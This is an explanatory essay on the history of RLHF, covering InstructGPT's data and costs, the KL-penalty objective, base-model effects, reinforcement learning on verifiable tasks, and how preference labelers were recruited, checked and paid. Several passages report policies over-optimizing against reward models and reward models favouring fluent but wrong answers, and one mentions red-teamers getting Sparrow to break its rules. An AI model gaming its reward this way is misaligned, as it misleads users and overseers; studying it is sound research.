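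The two fine-tuning runs together used 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. That figure leaves out the smaller reward model and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that the project, including experiments and human data, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

Because fine-tuning took so little computing and data, OpenAI said that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The lower scores on standard tests show that a small amount of training can still change a model considerably. But once GPT-3 existed, the computing needed to try RLHF on it was small enough not to be a serious obstacle.

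### Why public datasets did not work as well

In 2021, before InstructGPT, other researchers published FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions for training models. A dataset of film reviews, for example, can become thousands of requests to say whether a review is positive. These tasks came with correct answers, so nobody had to pay labelers to write new ones.

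Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections and kept the version of each model with the highest reward-model score. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models were better than plain GPT-3, but only about as good as GPT-3 with the few-shot text.

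Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with the supervised model is more informative, because none of the three had been through PPO. The supervised model had trained on fewer than 13,000 examples, yet the FLAN model beat it only 30% of the time and the T0 model only 27%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the two models as "slightly worse", which understates the difference. Instructions chosen to resemble customers' requests, with answers written by people, produced a better model than around 70 times as many examples from public datasets.

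The researchers attribute the weaker results of FLAN and T0 to public datasets mostly containing tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and questions with short answers. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while generating text and suggesting ideas made up about 57%. Public datasets also had less variety. Still, OpenAI's labelers judged the models on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and the reward model that selected the FLAN and T0 versions had learned from the same labelers. The test shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor match for those customers, not that they were worse training data for every purpose.

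### What was new in InstructGPT

Much of the method came directly from the summarization work. The 2020 project had already used initial supervised training, the comparison formula, PPO and the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues say they followed Ziegler's and Stiennon's groups, and OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" when it announced the models.

The technical additions were modest. Labelers ranked up to nine answers at a time, and processing the resulting pairs together prevented overfitting. Mixing pretraining text into the training reversed much of the drop in standard test scores, but it barely changed how often labelers preferred the model, so it can't explain InstructGPT's success with customers' prompts.

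The larger change was to train one model on whatever people asked for. The mathematics of RLHF already allowed this, and earlier researchers could have had labelers write varied instructions, as OpenAI did for its first version. But they couldn't have collected tens of thousands of real requests without a model that people already wanted to use. OpenAI got those requests because GPT-3 was useful enough to attract customers, and because the company released an early instruction-following model before finishing the full method.

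## How much does the payoff depend on the pretrained model?

The claim that RLHF "unlocks" abilities a model already has means that RLHF mostly raises the probability of answers the base model can already write, and rarely adds new ones. If that is right, the same labels and algorithm will improve a base model that sometimes writes good answers much more than one that almost never does.

### Reweighting the starting model

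The mathematics of the KL penalty supports this claim up to a point. For any prompt x, one policy gives the highest possible average of reward minus penalty:

π_best(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π_start is the model from before reinforcement learning, r is the reward model's score, and β is the weight of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving the formula for r(x, y) and substituting the result into the training objective shows that the average net reward of any policy π is

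β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_best)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_best and positive otherwise, so no other policy can do better.

The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley that interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose good answers score 2 higher than bad ones and β is 0.5. The factor for good answers is then e^4, or about 55, times the factor for bad ones. If the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time, the best policy does so 86% of the time. If the starting model does so 0.01% of the time, the best policy reaches only 0.5%.

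With a smaller β, the factor becomes enormous. At 0.02, the value for InstructGPT, a score gap of 1 gives a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. In theory, the penalty therefore rules out very little, because only an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, and language models normally give every possible answer some probability.

In practice, training can only reward answers the policy writes, and InstructGPT's policies wrote about eight for each prompt. Best-of-N selection shows how much this matters. If a model writes 16 answers and each is good with probability p, a perfect judge will find a good one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16.

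| How often the model writes a good answer | How often the best of 16 is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Getting from 0.01% to 81% by selection alone would take almost 17,000 attempts at each prompt.

Reinforcement learning can do better than selection because the policy changes as it trains. A labeler can still prefer the less bad of two bad answers, and training on that preference makes the policy's next answers slightly better. The one-legged robot of 2017 gradually learned to do a backflip this way. What the policy learns on easy prompts can also help with hard ones. The figures for selection therefore show how hard it is to get started, but they don't limit how much the policy can improve with training.

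### The base model as judge

The reward model is usually built from the base model too, so a weak base model can lead to both worse responses and less accurate scoring of them.

A weak writer needs a much more accurate judge than a strong one does. Suppose the judge accepts every good answer but also 5% of the bad ones, and a program picks at random from the accepted answers. If 10% of the writer's answers are good, the pick from 16 attempts is good 63% of the time, compared with 81% with a perfect judge. If only 0.01% are good, the pick is good less than 0.2% of the time even with unlimited attempts, because accepted bad answers outnumber good ones by 500 to 1.

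Gao and colleagues at OpenAI separately varied the size of the reward model, which scores answers, and the policy, which writes them. Collecting human opinions at every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model and tracked the policy's score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which they called the gold score.

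The gold score rose at first and later fell, which is over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. b determines how soon and how strongly over-optimization sets in. As the reward model grew, a hardly changed and b fell smoothly. The gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where d is the square root of KL, so a small drop in b can make a large difference. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak comes at a KL of 7.4. If b falls to 0.4, the peak moves to a KL of 20 and is about a third higher.

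Gao and colleagues did find something like a threshold in the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not pass this threshold with much less data, although the researchers mention conflicting internal results. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, but training once on four times as many did. Beyond the threshold, more data helped at every size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters also performed near chance, and Gao and colleagues left them out of the fits.

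Making the policy larger had a different effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from training. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy could move only about as far from its starting point before further training against the reward model lowered its gold score. The gap between the score used for training and the gold score was also almost the same for both.

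That head start is valuable because reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from the starting model. If the starting model writes good answers with probability p, a policy that writes only good answers must diverge from it by at least log(1/p), which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. A weaker model therefore has to move further from where it started.

These experiments compared only two policy sizes. The gold model was itself a language model and labeled every pair without random error, so the results don't show how well a larger reward model would learn from labelers who disagree or make mistakes. But the pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits results from methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Smaller models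 in that study relied more on simple features such as an answer's length.

Human comparisons gave a similar result for the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained conversational assistants in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained separate reward models on each half of their comparisons, then trained a policy against a reward model from one half and checked its progress with one from the other. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the score used for training rose above the other. Larger reward models were more resistant to this divergence. When small policies were trained against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually rated their answers poorly.

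Besides more general pretraining, a reward model can benefit from training on other data before it sees comparisons for its task. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues first trained reward models on public data from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on reverted vandalism from Wikipedia. Large reward models then needed far fewer task-specific comparisons to reach a given accuracy. The extra data helped even when it had little to do with the task, as when Stack Exchange data was used to prepare a model to judge summaries.

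### Seven sizes of assistant

Anthropic's two projects also measured what happened to the models' other abilities. In the 2021 project, Askell and colleagues put a long prompt before each request and did not yet use RLHF. The prompt consisted of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

The prompt made small models much worse on HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing Python functions, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount for large and small models.

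Bai and colleagues then trained models of the same seven sizes with RLHF. They started from models trained to behave as if the long prompt were always there. Unlike OpenAI, they did not fine-tune the models on labelers' example answers first or mix in pretraining text. To measure the effect, they averaged accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

RLHF lowered the average score for small models. For the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models, it raised the average when the prompt contained only the question, but left it about the same when the prompt also contained worked examples. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so we would expect RLHF to add little to them if it mostly teaches the same thing.

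The result is less clear evidence about the effect of size than it first appears. Nearly all the comparisons used answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few answers like those of the smaller policies. The tests also listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues warn that this format makes some improvements with size look misleadingly sudden.

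PPO alone lowered the test scores of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. The two projects used different prompts, tests and training stages, and no experiment has separated their effects. A large model can apparently keep its abilities through RLHF, but size does not guarantee it.

The rewards changed more steadily with size. When policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, for much of the training their scores rose roughly in proportion to √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small policies started lower and were less stable, but they gained about as much reward as large ones for the same increase in √KL. Bai and colleagues suggest that researchers could predict how well a large model will do from its starting score and a small model's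 training run.

### Why people preferred a much smaller model

The best-known argument against a large role for the base model is that feedback on a small model helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions.

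This is consistent with the lower test scores of small models, because people can prefer an answer for its form even when the model is no better at the task. Suppose GPT-3 writes better answers than the small model but answers an instruction only 30% of the time, and otherwise continues it with more instructions. If labelers prefer GPT-3's output in 80% of the cases where it does answer, and the small model's in all the others, the small model still wins 76% of the comparisons.

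The few-shot result suggests that form in this narrow sense isn't the whole explanation. The examples in the prompt should have led GPT-3 to attempt most requests, but they could convey only a little of what labelers wanted, such as how much detail to give or which limits to respect. InstructGPT had learned this from thousands of example answers and rankings. Judging by its TruthfulQA results, though, it was still no better informed than GPT-3.

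Bai and colleagues found that their small models became more popular with crowdworkers after RLHF, while their average test scores fell. The crowdworkers were not expected to check facts carefully, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The reward models learned similar preferences. In one test, written entirely by people, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the writer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other answer is a fluent explanation with wrong numbers for the Electoral College. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher.

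Labelers can also miss real differences in ability. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons between their prompted models and converted them to Elo ratings. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the result on the labelers' brief instructions and limited training, and on a payment system that rewarded finishing quickly.

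Human preference is therefore a poor measure of how much RLHF depends on the base model. Preference ratings rise quickly when a model learns to answer in the right form, which small models can also learn, and they may not reflect the knowledge or reasoning that larger models add.

### One thousand examples and no feedback

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, a Meta-led team took the argument for pretraining further in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people.

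If so, a small number of good examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They kept all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant but varied the prompts as much as possible.

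Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The figures include ties.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca project. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request and that half were excellent. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

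The comparison with DaVinci003 is weaker evidence against RLHF than it looks, because the two models were built on different base models. To measure what RLHF adds, the researchers would have had to apply it to LLaMA as well. Crowdworkers also judged single answers, and could have rewarded good style without noticing errors. GPT-4 and Claude still won more often than they lost, although their advantage could have come from better pretraining, more feedback, or both.

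LIMA showed that a strong base model can learn to behave like an assistant from 1,000 examples. This fits the earlier estimate that supervised fine-tuning provided about half of InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3. LIMA doesn't test the stronger half of the hypothesis, that later training teaches only style, because a model could learn new abilities from a different kind of training.

### Can reinforcement learning add abilities?

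Since 2025, researchers have tested that stronger claim mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with no labelers or reward model. This isn't RLHF, but it is a cleaner test of how much reinforcement learning can improve the language model, because the reward doesn't depend on unreliable judgments.

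*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but when k is in the hundreds it gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all.

The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Some trained models started almost 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, a test of difficult competition problems, but still fell behind.

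Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 80% but lowers B to 0.01%, because it makes the methods that work for A more likely and the one that works for B less likely. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 40%. But in 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model's chance of solving B is about 1%.

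Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not expand the range of solutions it can produce. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did expand that range. They studied the methods and open models of early 2025, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps might change the result.

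One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning, and argues from the results that the training promotes sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the result on those problems, though the sample is small. The team also found a similar pattern on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing.

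In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied whether models learn to combine skills they already have. They used a puzzle in which the model must combine several given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen in training. The researchers argue that pass@k alone doesn't reveal this.

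*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. But average accuracy can't settle the dispute, because the base models might have solved the same chains with enough attempts.

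*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. Reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, raising accuracy on one kind of pattern problem from 6% to 22%, but it did not help on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. This controlled study varied what models had learned in pretraining and how difficult the later tasks were. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, which Yue's account would not predict. It produced no gains on tasks that pretraining already covered or on tasks far beyond it. This pattern would be expected if a model can extend its abilities only from a point where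 it sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that organizing training in stages, known as a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

The claim that reinforcement learning only brings out what is already there is therefore too strong in general. There is better support for the weaker claim that it can build on partial success but has trouble creating the first success. There is less direct evidence about RLHF. Bai and colleagues gave their 52-billion-parameter programming model up to 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, and the version with RLHF did better than the one without it at every number of attempts. Unlike the models in Yue's study, it had not lost coverage. But the feedback contained almost no programming, and putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked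 slightly better than RLHF, so most of the improvement was probably in how the model used skills it already had.

Human comparisons might sometimes allow more progress than a program that only checks answers. If every attempt is wrong, the program scores them all 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, but a labeler can still prefer the attempt that comes closest. This works only if the labeler can tell which attempt is closest.

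### A threshold or a slope?

Most of these results change gradually with model size. Larger reward models are more accurate and harder to exploit, and labelers prefer larger prompted assistants until they stop noticing the difference. The clearest sign of a threshold is that RLHF lowered the test scores of Anthropic's small models and raised those of the two largest. But Anthropic trained no models between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and a gradual shift from losses to gains would also change sign at some size.

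Gradual improvement in the base model can still look like a threshold in the results. In the best-of-16 example, the success rate rises from 1.6% to 15% to 81% as the base model improves tenfold and then tenfold again. Researchers who tried the method at the first point would probably conclude that it didn't work, while those who tried it at the last would find it very effective, even though the method was the same.

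The steep part of that curve comes at different points for different tasks. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter models succeeded at summarizing in 2020 and at following customers' instructions in 2022, although both were smaller than some of the Anthropic models whose test scores fell. In the 2019 experiments, results differed by task even with the same base model, GPT-2. It could already write cheerful prose, and training on a small set of labels made it do so reliably. But it seldom wrote accurate summaries, and training on 12 times as many labels mostly taught it to copy.

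## How were the labelers hired, trained and checked?

Poor labeling partly caused the copied summaries of 2019. To avoid such failures, laboratories had to find suitable labelers, tell them what to look for, and notice when they chose badly.

The table shows how the main projects hired, trained and checked their labelers. An agreement rate is how often two people make the same choice on the same comparison. The 2019 rates aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because labelers in 2019 chose among four answers instead of two.

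| Year | Project | Supplier of labelers | People | Human labels | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Not named | Not stated | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Not reported |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI | Not stated | Up to 60,000 choices per model | Two labelers: 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries (chance: 25%) |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | At least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | Labeler and researcher: 77% (chance: 50%) |
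| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 answers | Two labelers: 73% (chance: 50%) |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Not stated | More than 100,000 comparisons | Labeler and researcher: about 63% (chance: 50%) |

### Rules for judging a hopping robot

In 2017, contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and judged pairs of clips on a web page, usually taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair. Those who judged Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip can be hard to follow for someone who has never played.

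The basic instruction to labelers was to "select the one in which better things happen". Even simple tasks needed more rules. For the one-legged robot, labelers first had to check whether its center moved to the right, and consider its height only if the two clips were about equal. For a robot arm reaching for a red dot, a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance was better than one in which it was close for a while and then far away. In the Atari games, a clip that showed the character dying was bad, but one that began after the death counted as average play.

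Christiano and colleagues could judge the labels without measuring agreement, by comparing them with synthetic labels based on the true reward. Where human labels gave worse results, the researchers suspected mistakes, differences between contractors on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace. On the hopping task, the policy's progress was irregular because one contractor had not followed the usual schedule.

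### Benchmark questions in 2019

Summaries have no hidden score to check the labels against. Ziegler and colleagues left recruitment and most of the checking to Scale AI, a company that supplies labels made by freelancers. They gave the company written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. For Reddit posts, the instructions consisted of four short points: a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately, and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the text.

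Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. When several of them chose the same answer to a question, Scale used that question as a benchmark. It then mixed the benchmark questions with the real ones, kept an estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly.

With benchmark questions, Scale could catch people who clicked at random, but it was less likely to catch a mistake that everyone shared, because the correct answers came from other labelers and Scale only sometimes checked them against the researchers' choices. The benchmark questions also used text from the untuned GPT-2, so freelancers could tell them from real questions once training had changed the policy's writing. In principle, someone could then answer the benchmark questions carefully and rush through the rest. Scale also had to return labels quickly because the policy was still training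 while the freelancers worked.

In an earlier version of the question, the researchers asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, which were hard to check. Two good labelers could put the answers in the same order but use different parts of the scale. If most ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the checks by always giving one of those numbers. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new outputs.

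### How much agreement is good?

On summaries, two labelers picked the same answer out of four 46% of the time in 2019, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. Both rates look low beside the 77% of 2020, but people who choose at random agree on 25% of four-way questions and 50% of two-way ones. A common correction measures how much of the possible agreement above chance people reached:

adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

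A result of 0% is what random choices would give, and 100% means that people always agree.

| Who judged the summaries | 2019, best of four | Adjusted | 2020, best of two | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |

The 2019 agreement figures come from an appendix table in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The table lists agreement between researchers and labelers as 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries, and agreement between two labelers as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. The main text, however, gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and labelers.

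The correction doesn't make the two scales fully comparable. If one person ranks four summaries A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they disagree about which is best but agree on five of the six pairs.

Even so, the change between the two years is too large for the scale to explain. The labelers agreed with the researchers much more in 2020 than in 2019. The researchers agreed with each other about as much in both years, so summaries had not become much easier to judge.

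The 2019 labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers on summaries, as we would expect if they shared a standard of their own, such as a preference for copied text. On sentiment, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the researchers 44% of the time, which looks more like carelessness or noise. But the researchers judged only 100 questions for each task, and the 5-point margins on their rates are nearly as large as these gaps. The questions used only the untuned GPT-2's answers, so the rates don't measure how well people agreed about the copied summaries that came later.

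### Teaching labelers to agree with the researchers

For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues began by judging many summaries themselves. They also hired a few labelers, discussed their disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited this group through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and through two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

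The work itself had more steps than in 2019:

1. The labeler reads each summary without the post and writes down what it seems to mean. This brings out ambiguities that someone who has already read the post might miss.
2. The labeler reads the post and compares the two summaries on a 9-point scale, from confidence that one is better to confidence that the other is.
3. For 10 to 20% of questions, other labelers answer the same question, so the researchers can measure agreement and show people where they differed.
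4. The researchers occasionally answer questions too and compare their choices with each labeler's.

Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest. To check whether labelers' standards were gradually changing, they included comparisons between the posters' summaries and those of one supervised model in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred the model's summaries stayed roughly constant.

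The new instructions listed six qualities, roughly from most to least important: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose, brevity and matching the style. A summary with any claim that wasn't in the post, however small, could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. The researchers admitted that no fixed rule could settle every conflict between these qualities, and told labelers that they would learn the balance through practice and feedback.

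One post shows why. A woman planning her wedding is anxious about dress shopping because her mother left when she was 14. She fears she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on the dresses. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this post because it was hard, but it shows the same conflict between accuracy and coverage that had divided the researchers in 2019.

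The 77% agreement with researchers is for summaries by one supervised model, whose output the researchers had judged most often. Across all the training data, the researchers estimate 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Two researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, so some disagreements came from misunderstandings or oversights that discussion could resolve.

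Combining several labelers' answers also increased agreement with the researchers. On questions with enough answers, a single labeler agreed with them 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If the labelers had made errors independently of each other, the majority would have agreed about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that labelers tended to differ from the researchers on the same questions. The project still usually collected one label per comparison, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

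### Screening for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's labelers had to judge stories, advice, advertisements and sometimes offensive requests. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested candidates before hiring them, and looked at four things:

- whether candidates flagged the same text as sensitive as the researchers did, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement
- whether they ranked answers to customers' prompts as the researchers did, also with a rough cutoff at 75%
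- how well they answered a few sensitive prompts that needed tact, with a rough cutoff at an average of 6 out of 7
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

The researchers wanted a team that could recognize offensive text about many groups, but they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they used the last question as a substitute. They kept the team to about 40 people, working full time, so that they could stay in close contact with everyone.

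The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers to check the results but not given the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. So the screening didn't produce higher agreement, although that wasn't its only purpose and the two groups may have judged different material. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned applied to other people hired in the same way.

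The instructions changed throughout the project. At first, labelers had to say whether each answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much guessing about how a customer would use it. The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer contained violent content, gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. For borderline cases, they suggested that labelers imagine which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help.

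### Short instructions at Anthropic, 23 rules at DeepMind

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers less guidance in its 2022 assistant project. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. Workers held conversations with a model, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. One of the few explicit instructions was that lying isn't helpful. In conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, workers chose the more harmful reply instead.

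Many of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and others came from Upwork. The team read some of their conversations and kept the workers who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, assuming that people who wrote well and asked interesting questions would also judge replies well. The team measured how often workers agreed with the researchers only afterwards, and the rate was about 63%, or 26% after adjusting for chance.

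The assistants still became more popular with crowdworkers after training, so high agreement isn't strictly necessary. Random disagreement mostly averages out. If 63% of people prefer one reply to another, the comparison formula gives the preferred reply a score 0.53 higher, and a reward model can learn even a gap that small from enough comparisons. But if nearly all labelers make the same mistake, such as preferring copied sentences or confident wrong answers, more labels only teach the reward model that mistake more reliably. Anthropic's method had this weakness too, since its reward models scored a fluent answer with wrong facts higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

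DeepMind announced a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving medical advice. People chose the best of several replies. They also tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, then judged whether it had. After Sparrow was trained, they succeeded about 8% of the time.

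Ziegler and colleagues recommended narrower questions in 2019 because they give labelers less to weigh up. But someone has to think of the rules first, and may leave out things that labelers would notice on their own. No experiment compared narrow and broad questions using the same model and budget.

### Pay and conditions

None of these projects published what its preference labelers earned. The $36 for 5,000 labels in 2017 was an estimate. In 2020, labelers received an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, but Stiennon and colleagues don't give the amount.

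How labelers are paid can affect their labels. Labelers paid a fixed sum per comparison lose money by checking summaries carefully, unlike those paid by the hour. Anthropic's earlier project had used a payment system that rewarded speed. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

The best evidence on working conditions is a voluntary, anonymous survey of the InstructGPT labelers. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and 2 were neutral. All 19 were glad to have done the work, though 6 found it repetitive. However, fewer than half of the roughly 40 labelers replied, and the people who sent the survey also decided which labelers got more work.

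Descriptions of RLHF often confuse preference labeling with a different job that OpenAI outsourced to Kenya. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that employees of the outsourcing company Sama had read and labeled passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some told him that the work had left them with lasting distress. OpenAI wanted the labels for a program to detect toxic text and help filter it out of training data and chatbot replies. The Sama workers sorted passages into categories but did not compare a model's answers, and their labels did not train InstructGPT's reward model. The report is strong evidence of the harm to workers involved in making ChatGPT safe to release, but it is not evidence of what the preference labelers earned.

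Labeling has since become a large industry. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Reuters reported the following month that a rival, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to train models, was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. Laboratories still buy comparisons, but they also pay specialists to write difficult problems and the criteria for grading answers, work that few of the 2017 contractors could have done.

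### Whose judgments were they?

Two small surveys describe some of OpenAI's labelers. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Survey of labelers | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 21 | 19 |
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | None listed | 22% |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85% | 89% |

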